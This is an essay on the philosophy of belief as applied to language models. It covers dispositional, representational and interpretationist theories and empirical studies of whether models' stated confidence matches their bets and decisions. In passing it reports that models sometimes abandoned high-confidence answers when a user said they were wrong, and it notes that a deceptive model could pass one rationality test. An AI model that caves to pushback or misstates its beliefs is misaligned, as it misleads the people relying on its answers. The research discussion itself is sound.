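Suppose a guest asks for a beer and Joe says he has none. If Joe is being stingy, his denial is no reason to doubt that he believes there is beer in the fridge. Schwitzgebel concludes that the dispositions in a stereotype hold only ceteris paribus. Joe will agree that there is beer if he hears the question, understands the language, can physically answer and has not decided to lie. This list of conditions could go on.

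A failure is excused if one of these unstated conditions does not hold, or if something else compatible with the disposition stops it from showing. Joe would have an excuse if he had briefly blacked out, or if speaking would set off a bomb. But if he denies having beer and we can find no outside cause, lie or misunderstanding, we naturally conclude that he doesn't know it is there.

Other excuses are less clear. Joe may know that his fridge is full of Budweiser but think that Budweiser is not a kind of beer. Distraction and faulty reasoning also excuse people only partly. What counts as an excuse can also depend on the purpose of the assessment. If Joe physically cannot pronounce "beer", that excuses his silence when we want to know what he believes, but not when a doctor is testing his tongue.

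Schwitzgebel leaves open whether a disposition must show itself whenever all its conditions hold. If it must, the list of conditions may be endless unless it ends with "and nothing prevents it", which he admits some would call cheating. If it need not, a disposition can be present without showing itself, as in tendency accounts of laws.

### The search for a principle

Schwitzgebel considers whether a single principle could separate excused failures from those that count. Perhaps a failure is excused when it affects only a narrow range of situations. Joe's failures are limited in this way when he lies, misunderstands or gives in to a threat. Once the gunman leaves, or the guest switches to English, he will match the stereotype again. But if he denies having beer for no apparent reason, we expect him to depart from the stereotype in other ways as well.

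He concludes that this principle adds nothing. People excuse failures of any generalisation, whether about rush-hour traffic or river erosion, when those failures do not affect how well it holds overall. Saying that a failure is excused when it leaves the generalisation broadly accurate only restates the meaning of "ceteris paribus".

We still have to estimate empirically how widely the generalisation will fail, given that it has failed here, and judge how much failure in those situations matters. We may be able to tolerate it because the situations are marginal or because other generalisations cover them. Schwitzgebel thinks that we can make both judgements by practised intuition at least as well as by any set of rules, and that the same is true in the most robust sciences.

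In a note, he cites Nancy Cartwright, and Pietroski and Rey, for the argument that hedged generalisations are not vacuous. Pietroski and Rey offer only weak support, because their conditions admit almost anything. But the account has some content of its own, because estimating how widely a generalisation will fail yields predictions.

| Proposed explanation of Joe's denial | What it predicts |
|---|---|
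| He is stingy with his beer | He goes to the fridge once the guest has left |
| He misunderstood the question | He says yes when the guest rephrases it |
| A gunman told him to deny it | He says yes when the gunman has gone |
| He doesn't know the beer is there | He buys more on the way home, and is surprised to find some already in the fridge |

Any of the first three explanations can turn out to be wrong when offered as an excuse. The account also rules out the claim that a model which has answered "Paris" ten thousand times believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Anyone defending that claim would have to name situations in which the model does speak, infer and act as if the tower were in Rome, and they may find none except those in which someone has told it to.

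However, "narrow" is hard to measure. A spy who keeps her cover for forty years departs from the stereotype in nearly every conversation about her country, but she has an excuse. The range must therefore include situations that never arise, such as one in which she learns that she is safe, and there is no standard way to count these. Intuition may be good enough for misers and liars, but an investigator who relies on it for language models should at least write down in advance the situations in which she expects a failure to stop.

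The judgement about importance can't be tested in this way, because two people could agree on everything Joe would do and still disagree about whether he believes there is beer in the fridge. Schwitzgebel accepts this, since they would disagree only about a convenient shorthand for facts they agree on. Each attribution would still have content, but a third person would learn little from it until she knew what the speaker was using it for.

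### Between believing and not believing

Some people only partly match the stereotype for a belief and have no excuse for the mismatch. Schwitzgebel describes Ellen, who studied Spanish for four years and readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when she is talking about a male anarchist. She would reject the rule if such a word came to mind, but usually none does. We can say she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but not if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in conversation.

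Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it, and over lunch she condemns the parenting of a friend whose daughter uses drugs. But she is afraid when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that she thinks he smokes.

Each woman is confident of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others. This differs from being unsure, as when someone is 60 per cent confident about an election. Schwitzgebel holds that the women are in between believing and not believing. Once we have described their dispositions fully, there is no further fact about what they really believe.

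He thinks Kripke's Pierre, who doesn't connect "Londres" with "London", may be another such case, since he has only some of the dispositions of a person who believes that London is ugly. Forgetting can also leave a person with only some of the dispositions. Someone who once knew a telephone number by heart may later need a prompt to recall it, and later still may only recognise it in a list. Her confidence can depend entirely on the prompt.

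In-between cases have to be the exception, because stereotypes are useful only if people who match part of one usually match the rest. People also pressure one another to conform to them. If someone loves ice cream on some days and hates it on others for no apparent reason, her friends will want to know whether she "really" likes it.

This suggests that the model that affirms p on 95 per cent of ordinary prompts and 40 per cent of hostile ones may be in between believing p and not believing it, with nothing more to discover. But an investigator should not choose this description too quickly, because if she can find an excuse for the failures that also predicts where they stop, she has learned something the description leaves out.

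### Circularity and super-Spartans

Roderick Chisholm raised a classic objection to dispositional theories in 1957. Suppose Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway station in twenty-five minutes. He is disposed to go there only if he wants to meet her and has some idea of the way. So any description of the disposition uses other mental terms, as in Davidson's example of life on Mars, and the theory is circular.

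Schwitzgebel agrees, but says the objection affects only those who want to replace talk of belief with talk of behaviour. He wants to say when it is right to attribute a particular belief to a person, and for that he can take her other mental states for granted. This is a good reply in Joe's case, because nobody doubts that he has some beliefs and desires, but people do doubt whether a language model has any.

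Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, mentions a way out of the circle that he takes from David Lewis. In principle, we could write down all the connections that cognitive states have with one another, with behaviour and with experience, and then replace every cognitive term with a placeholder. This would leave only the claim that the system has some states connected in these ways. That claim would not be circular, although nobody has written it out in full.

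Hilary Putnam attacked the link between mind and behaviour more directly in 1963. He imagined "super-Spartans", who feel pain but show almost none of the usual signs of it. Galen Strawson later imagined "weather watchers", who have beliefs and desires about the weather but are constitutionally unable to act on them.

Schwitzgebel replies that both groups would still have the right experiential and cognitive dispositions, and that they have ordinary excuses for their missing behaviour. The super-Spartans have a strong interest in hiding their pain, and the weather watchers cannot act. This reply depends on the inner dispositions, because without them we could attribute any belief about the weather to a motionless creature and excuse every failure to show it.

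### Kripke on ideal conditions

Kripke's objection concerns meaning, but it applies to any theory that relies on ideal conditions. He asked what makes it true that someone means addition by "+", and not a function he called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

If someone has never added numbers as large as 57, her past answers fit both addition and a function that matches addition for smaller numbers but otherwise gives 5. A dispositional theory says that she means addition because she is disposed to give the sum. Asked for 68 + 57, she would answer 125, not 5. But some numbers are too large for anyone to grasp, and some people are disposed to make mistakes.

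The obvious repair is to ask what a speaker would answer under ideal conditions. According to *A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument*, Kripke replied that nobody can specify these conditions without assuming what she means. If we gave her a much larger brain, she might go mad. If we stipulate that she can carry out her intentions, we assume that she already intends to add numbers.

Simon Blackburn thought dispositions could extend further than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he pointed out that a glass on earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, though it could never get there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass would be the same kind of object there, whereas a person would need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't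 make her a potential world champion.

*Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions* (Guardo 2012) notes that Kripke never proved that ideal conditions cannot be described independently, and only said that "a little experimentation" would show it. Jared Warren has since proposed such a description. On his view, someone means addition if she reliably gives the sum in the great majority of normal situations, meaning those where she is not drunk, exhausted or otherwise impaired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed person might mean some function like quus and keep computing it wrongly. Warren could reply that anyone who reliably gives sums when clear-headed means addition, but Kripke's sceptic would ask what justifies that claim.

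Schwitzgebel does not have to solve this problem, since he isn't trying to explain meaning in other terms. But one of his excusing conditions is circular in a similar way. Joe's denial that there is beer is a lie only if he believes there is some, so we cannot call it a lie without assuming the belief we are trying to establish. We can avoid this by using evidence that we can describe without assuming the belief. If Joe also hides his crisps when guests arrive, and goes to the fridge as soon as they leave, we have reason to think he was lying.

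### Whether dispositions explain anything

Representationalists hold that believing something involves storing a mental representation of it and using it in the right way. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend this view and argue that Schwitzgebel's account leaves the important facts about belief unexplained.

One of their examples is a 1950s experiment in which people sorted playing cards. Those told to make a pile of spades and clubs were faster and more accurate than those told to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, though these are the same cards. A representationalist can explain this by saying that the second group's representation of the task contained negations, which take extra work to process. A dispositionalist can report that people who believe they must sort non-diamonds are disposed to sort slowly, but this only repeats the result.

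They also cite a 1959 study by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. Participants did a boring task, then accepted either $1 or $20 to tell other people that it was fun. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie but $1 was not, so the people paid $1 came to believe they had told the truth in order to go on thinking well of themselves.

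On this view, Geraldine holds two contradictory beliefs, that her son smokes and that he doesn't, rather than being in between. She stores these beliefs in separate fragments. When talk of teenagers and drugs brings both to mind, she feels uncomfortable and relieves the discomfort by judging her friend harshly. Schwitzgebel includes this detail in his story, but his theory gives no reason to expect it.

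Schwitzgebel replies that dispositions do explain things, as when we say that a glass broke because it was fragile. In 2002 he had also said that he could identify a belief with whatever inner state causes the behaviour, provided that state always accompanies the right dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that no single kind of brain state always accompanies them, and that if the inner state is a representation, Schwitzgebel has conceded the argument.

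His other reply is that experiments on people show how human minds work, not what belief is in general. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan speaks, acts and feels exactly as Trina does but has a very different inner architecture, so we invent a word and say that Jordan "schmelieves" it. We would soon want another word for what the two have in common, and that word would be more useful than either of the first two. In his blog post *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), he says he would abandon his view if scientists found the structure that people have when they believe something.

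Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, also argues that representationalists have trouble saying which representations a person stores. Someone who believes there are eight planets seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, and fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think researchers can use reaction times to decide such questions, because retrieving a stored belief is usually faster than inferring a new one. But they add that "ceteris isn't always paribus", because remembering an old password may take longer than working out that the universe contains more atoms than there have been presidents named Bush.

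Representationalists therefore need excuses too. If they can explain away any failure by saying that the belief was stored but inaccessible, the claim that it was stored is as empty as any other claim with an unlimited hedge. Reaction times and recognition tests prevent this by providing independent evidence of storage.

The experiments show that we need to know about mechanisms to explain human belief, but they do not show that Jordan lacks beliefs. Still, without some account of the mechanism, it is hard to know whether a pattern will continue. We know from long experience of people that Joe's surprise at an empty fridge usually goes together with his readiness to offer beer. We cannot assume that the corresponding dispositions go together in a language model.

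### Whether beliefs have stereotypes

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, doubt that most beliefs have a stereotype, because what people do depends on how a belief combines with their other mental states. Someone who thinks a cup contains hemlock will normally leave it alone, but Socrates knew his cup contained hemlock and drank it. Moore and Botterill distinguish beliefs by how regularly they combine with desires.

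| Connection with desires | Example | What the believer does |
|---|---|---|
| Customary | It is raining | Usually takes an umbrella |
| Active but variable | It is 6.30 a.m. | Goes back to sleep, or leaps up to catch a train |
| Remote | Napoleon died on St Helena | Usually nothing |

In the remote cases, they think the only candidate for a stereotypical disposition is saying yes when asked, and even that requires a wish to be informative. They call this a "quiz-game" version of the theory and find it "lamentably thin". In their view, a belief is stored information, and behaviour is only evidence of it. Defining a belief by what people do with it would be like defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes on various kinds of transport, and using "ceteris paribus" to excuse exceptions such as limping.

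An example in Schwitzgebel's 2025 paper suggests a reply. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will normally refuse to wear them, but might put them on to repel an unwanted suitor. He says that the disposition to make this choice is part of having the belief, not merely compatible with it. The stereotype for believing that it is 6.30 a.m. could likewise include dispositions to sleep in if one wants rest and to get up if one has a train to catch.

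This answers the complaint that variable beliefs have no stereotype, but it also shows where the stereotype comes from. We work out that the dungarees will repel the suitor by applying the belief–desire generalisation, that is, by asking what would get the person what she wants if her belief were true. The stereotype is as reliable as that generalisation and needs the same hedge.

Remote beliefs also involve more dispositions than Moore and Botterill suggest. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena will infer that he died on an island, and will be surprised to find a plaque in Paris marking the place of his death. Moore and Botterill's point still matters for language models that only produce text. Much of what people ask them about is remote in this sense, so the case for attributing beliefs to them rests heavily on the sincere-answer generalisation.

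### Robots, language models and belief*

Schwitzgebel calls his view "superficialism" because it makes belief depend on how a system would act and what it would experience, rather than on its brain or internal architecture. A language model could therefore have beliefs even if nothing inside it resembled a human mind. But he also thinks experience is central to belief, because we want to know what our friends feel as well as what they will do. A being with no experiences could at most be an in-between case.

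When he wrote, most scientists and members of the public thought that AI systems were not yet conscious in any meaningful sense. He expects this consensus to break down, and a new one to be a long time coming. People will need to talk about what these systems will do in the meantime, so he proposes a concept that leaves experience out. He calls it belief*, and David Chalmers's "quasi-belief" is a similar idea. A language model has the belief* that P if:

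- it consistently outputs P, or something to the same effect, when asked directly;
- it frequently does so when P is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely outputs the negation of P, a claim not to know, or the negation of something that obviously follows from P and its other beliefs*;
- it commonly draws obvious and important conclusions from P together with its other beliefs*;
- these dispositions are fairly stable, unless it receives new evidence against P.

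In March 2025 he concluded that language models did not meet these conditions in general. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes preferred eggs, and sometimes declined to choose. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then listed the elements in order and correctly concluded that it was cobalt. But the models were very stable on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and he thought this was probably enough for belief*. Newer models have replaced both, so his verdict on the harder cases may no longer hold.

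Most of the hedges in this list are about frequency, so someone still has to decide which prompts to count. Belief* also needs excusing conditions, just as belief does, including some specific to prompts. Schwitzgebel's own standard is that an attribution should be good enough for the purpose at hand.

Leaving out experience also weakens his reply to Putnam. A super-Spartan has feelings even if she never shows them. But we can describe the cognitive dispositions that count towards belief* in terms of behaviour, so a system that would conceal a piece of information in every possible situation would not have the belief*.

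He expects people to find such talk almost unavoidable with robots that move among them. If a robot that helps a nurse goes straight to the right drawer for a patient's pills, people will say it knows where they are. If someone secretly moves the pills and the robot goes to the old drawer, they will say it thinks the pills are still there. A more advanced robot might also tell others that the pills are in that drawer, then ask who moved them when it finds the drawer empty. "Believes" is a convenient word for predicting all this, and people will not want to add the asterisk when they speak.

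He thinks the looser use will eventually seem literal, and asking whether the robot "really" believes anything will sound like a philosopher's quibble. He predicts that the word "belief" will change its meaning, and that people who want to talk about consciousness will have to use other words. He does not claim this would show that robots believe things in the present sense. In that sense, a robot without experiences would still be at best an in-between case, however clearly it had beliefs*.

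## Belief as what best predicts behaviour

Schwitzgebel takes one belief at a time and asks whether a system has enough of the dispositions that go with it. Interpretationism instead holds that a system has whichever beliefs and desires, taken together, best make sense of its behaviour as that of a rational agent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a recent version by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which an attribution is correct if and only if someone who assumes it, and treats the system as rational, can predict what the system does "sufficiently well".

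A dispositionalist attaches "ceteris paribus" to each disposition, and a defender of psychological laws attaches it to each law. An interpretationist doesn't need any single generalisation to hold, so she applies the hedge to the whole set of attributions. Ann may stay in her chair and Joe may deny having beer, but neither failure matters much if the set still predicts what they do. The interpretationist therefore needs no completers or list of interfering factors, but she does have to say how much failure is acceptable across the set.

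### Dennett and Davidson

Daniel Dennett often used the example of a chess computer. Someone could predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but neither method is practical during a game. It is easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and then work out the best move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. In *True Believers* (1981), he argued that to be a believer is just to be a system for which this strategy reliably predicts a wide range of behaviour.

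Dennett imagined Martians who know enough physics to predict every movement on earth. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares in General Motors, they can predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials. But countless other movements would have placed the same order, and Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern. Similarly, someone who calculated each token from a model's weights and context could predict "Paris" every time without noticing that hundreds of different questions lead to the same answer.

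Davidson began with an interpreter who has to work out what a speaker means and what he believes at the same time. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more probably uses the word "yawl" for ketches. The interpreter prefers this explanation because it makes the friend right about the boat in front of him. Davidson called the general policy the principle of charity. He thought it was compulsory, because we could not understand someone as having beliefs at all if those beliefs were mostly false or inconsistent.

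The two versions differ over which systems can have beliefs. Dennett was willing to treat a thermostat as a very simple believer. Davidson thought that only a creature that interprets the speech of others can have beliefs, which excludes thermostats and dogs but does not clearly exclude language models. He also held that words get their meaning partly from the objects that usually prompt speakers to use them, which is harder to apply to a system that has encountered the Eiffel Tower only in text.

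### How well is well enough

We cannot judge whether predictions are good enough from their success rate alone. The travel program that always booked Paris agreed with the belief–desire generalisation in 93 per cent of bookings. An interpreter should compare the accuracy of her predictions with what someone could achieve without attributing beliefs, and include situations in which that simpler method would fail.

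The interpreter also has to limit which beliefs and desires she may attribute. Suppose a model keeps answering "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. She could say that it believes the tower is in Rome and wants to mislead everyone. For almost any belief and any behaviour, some desire would make the behaviour rational, so an interpreter who can choose desires freely can fit every record of behaviour perfectly. Her attributions then rule out no behaviour, just as a generalisation rules out nothing if an investigator invents a new excuse each time it fails.

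In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them one by one, even if the description contains errors. Suppose a model is asked where the Eiffel Tower is in 1,000 conversations and answers "Paris" in 950 of them. "It believes the tower is in Paris, with 50 exceptions" is much shorter than the full record. Another interpreter might add that the model gives in to angry users, which makes the description longer but leaves only ten exceptions. Dennett accepted that two interpreters could balance simplicity against error differently, and that there might be no further fact about which of them was right.

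So "sufficiently" has no fixed value, and Dennett thinks it doesn't need one. This is a limited problem, because interpreters who disagree about the cut-off can still agree on how many errors each description leaves and whether one is more accurate than another of the same length.

### What the assumption of rationality does

Allais's choices show that the assumption that people are rational is false as a description. Dennett, replying to the philosopher Stephen Stich, discussed a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents. Unless he is cheating, no set of beliefs and desires makes this reasonable. But we still expect him to look surprised when we point out the mistake, and to hand over two more cents. Attributing beliefs and desires to him lets us predict his behaviour before and after the mistake, but not the mistake itself.

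The assumption therefore looks more like an idealisation, as when astronomers treat an orbit as an ellipse. An idealisation is legitimate if the departures from it are small or have explanations of their own. Fumbling and poor arithmetic can explain the boy's departures, but with a language model an investigator first has to measure how large the departures are.

A third possibility is that rationality prescribes what a system ought to believe. A system's failure to do so then counts against the system, not the theory. But we can predict behaviour from a norm only if the system tends to follow it, and not everything is subject to such norms. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish the irrational from the arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, whereas a toaster is arational because the norms do not apply to it.

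Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether coherence norms apply to a model depends on its training. Beliefs are supposed to be true. Unlike imagining it, believing that you are the head chef of a French restaurant is a mistake if you aren't. In the first stage of training, a model only learns how text continues. Its internal states only need to help it match text from the internet, which is full of contradictions, so nothing requires these states to be consistent. Later training can reward truthful answers. The states may then acquire truth as an aim, and because truths never contradict one another, consistency becomes a requirement too. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters reward what they think is true, which may not be connected closely enough to the truth.

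To apply norms about degrees of belief, they need a way to measure them. They use the probabilities the model gives to different answers when asked "Is it the case that p?":

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here cr(p) is the model's credence in p, or how strongly it believes p. The total probability of all the ways of assenting is as(p), and the total for all the ways of dissenting is ds(p). If a model gives 54 per cent to forms of "yes", 6 per cent to forms of "no" and 40 per cent to evasions, its credence in p is 0.54/0.60, or 90 per cent. The argument for this measure is that more confidence makes "yes" more probable, "all things being equal", and models that have learned to lie are excluded. The measure therefore relies on the sincere-answer generalisation, including its hedge.

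Their argument that credences should obey the laws of probability comes from the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in p and 0.6 in not-p. We can score its inaccuracy by counting true as 1 and false as 0, squaring each credence's distance from the truth, and adding the results. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 are less inaccurate whether p is true or false.

| Credence in p and in not-p | Inaccuracy if p is true | Inaccuracy if p is false |
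|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate however the world turns out. Anything that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent. But a language model that aims at the truth may also be under pressure from its earlier training to reproduce inconsistent text, so when it contradicts itself, we can't easily tell whether it has broken a norm of rationality or done what that training required. Hofweber and colleagues think that separating these explanations would require training a model on text whose consistency the researchers control.

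### Sixteen answers from one number

The economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder tested the interpretationist's claim more directly. They asked whether one inferred degree of belief could predict many different answers and decisions by the same model. They used nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and 500 cases in each of three domains:

- In a medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
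- In games of Werewolf, where some players have secret roles, it reads a transcript and the unknown is whether a particular player is a werewolf.
- In social science, it reads about a survey experiment and the unknown is which of two conditions produced the higher average.

For every case, they asked each model 16 questions in separate conversations.

| Kind of question | Number | Example from the kidney cases |
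|---|---|---|
| Report of probability | 3 | Give a number from 0 to 1, choose from a five-point scale of likelihood, or choose one of five ranges |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient be screened? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case is twice as costly as screening a healthy patient |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |

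They represent the model's degree of belief in a given case by a hidden number, z, between 0 and 1. For a decision j, the probability that the model says yes is given by

logit Pr(yes to j | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ greater than 0

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. αⱼ reflects how readily the model accepts in that kind of decision, and βⱼ reflects how sharply its choice depends on z. Suppose that for one bet β is 2 and α is the natural logarithm of 4. The odds of accepting are then four times the square of the odds given by z. The model accepts 20 per cent of the time at z = 0.2, 50 per cent at z = 1/3 and 90 per cent at z = 0.6.

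When the model reports a probability as a number, the report follows a Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ) distribution. Its average is z, and a larger φ keeps reports closer to that average. This puts the hidden number on the same scale as ordinary probabilities.

Two restrictions give the theory content. A higher z must always make "yes" more likely, and once z is fixed, the 16 answers must be statistically independent, so any correlation among them has to come from z. Smolin and Wilder point out that without restrictions, a single real number could encode any behaviour. The two restrictions rule out in advance the free choice of desires that would make interpretation empty.

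They estimated the α, β and φ values on some cases and tested the predictions on others. In each test case, they inferred z from the three reports to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the reports. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Predictions for capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95 and accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. Adding a second hidden number or using a more flexible curve did not noticeably improve the predictions.

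These tests used kinds of decision that the researchers had already seen the model make. For a harder test, they used a single α and β for all the decisions with thresholds, costs or bets:

logit Pr(yes to j | z) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τⱼ)]

Here τⱼ is the probability above which the instructions imply that the model should say yes. The researchers could fit α and β on the threshold and cost framings and predict bets, or fit them on the patient and werewolf domains and predict answers about experiments. For the most capable models, the ranking of yes and no decisions remained almost perfect, and the predictions accounted for about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation, even when both the framing and the domain were new. Weaker models became much less predictable.

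For the best models, an investigator may not need to ask 16 questions to find out one belief. The numerical report alone gave over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive success that all the other answers gave together. For weak models, the report was a much poorer guide.

In their last experiment, Smolin and Wilder looked at instances, since the same model can reason differently in each conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain, five times per case, without stating a probability. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning, which gave 750 reports for each model and domain. About half the variation within a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. In a related test, answers given after one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers given after another, but answers given after the same reasoning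 usually predicted each other better.

### A refused bet

Suppose a model reports a 60 per cent chance that a patient has kidney disease, then refuses a bet that gains 2 points if he has it and loses 1 if he does not. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth 2p − (1 − p) points on average. This is positive whenever p is above 1/3, so the model should accept the bet. By refusing at 60 per cent, it gives up 0.8 points on average.

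The refusal may be a sampling fluke, in which case the model will usually accept when asked again. Or the 60 per cent may be a bad measurement, in which case the model's other answers will suggest a lower figure. The model may also be risk-averse or suspicious of any bet. If so, it should also refuse similar bets on werewolves and experiments, but still follow an instruction to screen anyone with a probability above a third.

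Smolin and Wilder found this last pattern in weaker models, which often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms. They suggest that these models may still have degrees of belief, but do not convert them into decisions as instructed. The strongest model they examined for this, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed thresholds and showed almost no framing effects.

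A model can have high concordance and still ignore the stated payoffs. If it always accepted the bet above 70 per cent and never below, for example, it would be easy to predict once its α and β were known. The main test measures whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. A separate test compares its thresholds with the instructed ones to see whether it acts as the instructions imply. An interpretationist who wants to treat the model as a rational agent needs it to pass both tests, or needs an independent reason to attribute a dislike of betting to it.

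### Evidence of incoherence

Earlier models often failed to follow a decision rule when researchers imposed one. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They asked for each model's confidence about future events, then offered it bets at the odds from a forecasting site, with $100 to spend and an instruction to bet in line with its beliefs. Even in the best combination of model and method, the model bet on the side its stated confidence favoured only 79 per cent of the time. Several strong models bet on the opposite side more often than not.

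Most of the models could place a sensible bet on a fair coin, so they did not simply lack the arithmetic. They may instead have bet on what they expected to happen. But a model that gives an event a 20 per cent chance should bet on it if the market price implies 10 per cent, even though it expects the event not to occur. The models also tended to pick the same sides whether they were told to maximise money or its logarithm, so their betting had a pattern that a better interpretation might capture.

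In another test, Pal and colleagues asked trivia questions and let the models use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. Models generally searched more when their confidence was low, but the connection was only moderate, and close to zero for some combinations of model and method. When a user told them they were wrong, models sometimes abandoned high-confidence answers and defended low-confidence ones. A model's calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches its success rate, poorly predicted whether it acted on that confidence.

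*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar gap. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering when wrong answers were heavily penalised and abstaining would have scored better. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, a model should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent confident.

A critic could say these tests assume the wrong goals. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, including Wilder, avoid this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) by making no assumption about the model's preferences. They asked each model for a probability in one conversation and a diagnosis in another, where it could also defer. They used 200 patients, five repetitions and four medical tasks, with Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5.

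Their main test checks whether a model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. For example, a model might give two groups of patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease but diagnose the disease in only one of them. Its decisions would contain extra information if the patients in that group did have the disease more often. The test found such information in all 16 combinations of model and task. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 15 per cent on average for Llama, and by 5 or 6 per cent for the other models.

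The other test requires that, as the stated probability rises, choices shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. Choices clearly shifted this way in nine combinations. In six others, the evidence did not rule out that choices stayed the same between some levels of probability, and Llama violated the condition in the fever task. Yamin and colleagues proved that the data pass both tests if and only if they are indistinguishable from those of an approximately rational agent who holds the stated belief. They add that a sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

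Yamin and colleagues' results differ from Smolin and Wilder's partly because the two studies treat different things as the belief. Yamin and colleagues used one stated probability. Smolin and Wilder applied a similar test to a degree of belief inferred from all 16 answers, and for capable models the leftover information was small, below 5 per cent by their relative measure. But the decision is one of those 16 answers, so the inferred belief already reflects it, which makes the test easier to pass.

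Acting in line with one's beliefs also differs from having beliefs that are consistent with each other. If a quarter of patients smoke, and the risk of a disease is 30 per cent for smokers and 10 per cent for others, the overall risk must be 15 per cent. Yamin and colleagues checked the models' probabilities in this way and found substantially larger inconsistencies than in a statistical model trained on the real data. The models that acted most consistently on their probabilities did not reliably have probabilities that were consistent with each other.

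Beliefs should also fit together over time. Bayes's rule determines how much a belief should change on new evidence. If a disease has a 20 per cent probability and a test result is three times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones, the result raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, and the probability to 43 per cent. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account. They measured the distance between the model's update and the one Bayes's rule requires, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb.

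The rules of thumb often produced better results on the task than exact calculation. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' own probabilities misdescribe the world, so that reasoning correctly from them leads to worse answers. Under the principle of charity, an interpreter should treat a subject as both consistent and mostly right, but here she may have to choose between the two. If she takes the model's stated probabilities as its beliefs, its successful updates look irrational, but if she goes by its successes, she has to treat some of those statements as mistaken reports of what it believes.

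Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally break Bayes's rule when they update without explicit reasoning. Models that reasoned step by step and could run code came close to the correct answer, even in problems with no exact formula. An interpretationist can accept this, since people also become more coherent when they have time and paper. But "the model updates rationally" then holds only under specified conditions, which qualify the attribution.

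### Good fit or lawlike regularity

Smolin and Wilder could use their formula to predict decisions of a kind, and in a domain, that they had not used to fit it, so their result is more than a good fit to past answers. An accidental pattern, like the colour of the fruits in a basket, would give no reason to expect this. Predictability also rose with general capability across models from several developers, so it doesn't seem to be peculiar to one company's training.

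Still, the evidence covers a limited range. Every question concerned a single unknown with two possible answers, and no user argued with the model or gave it a character to play in conversation. The researchers also kept only cases in which they could read all 16 answers, which excluded none of the cases for GPT-5.6 Terra but 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. These favourable conditions are reasonable and were set without looking at whether the answers agreed, but the results do not show how consistent a model's answers would be outside them.

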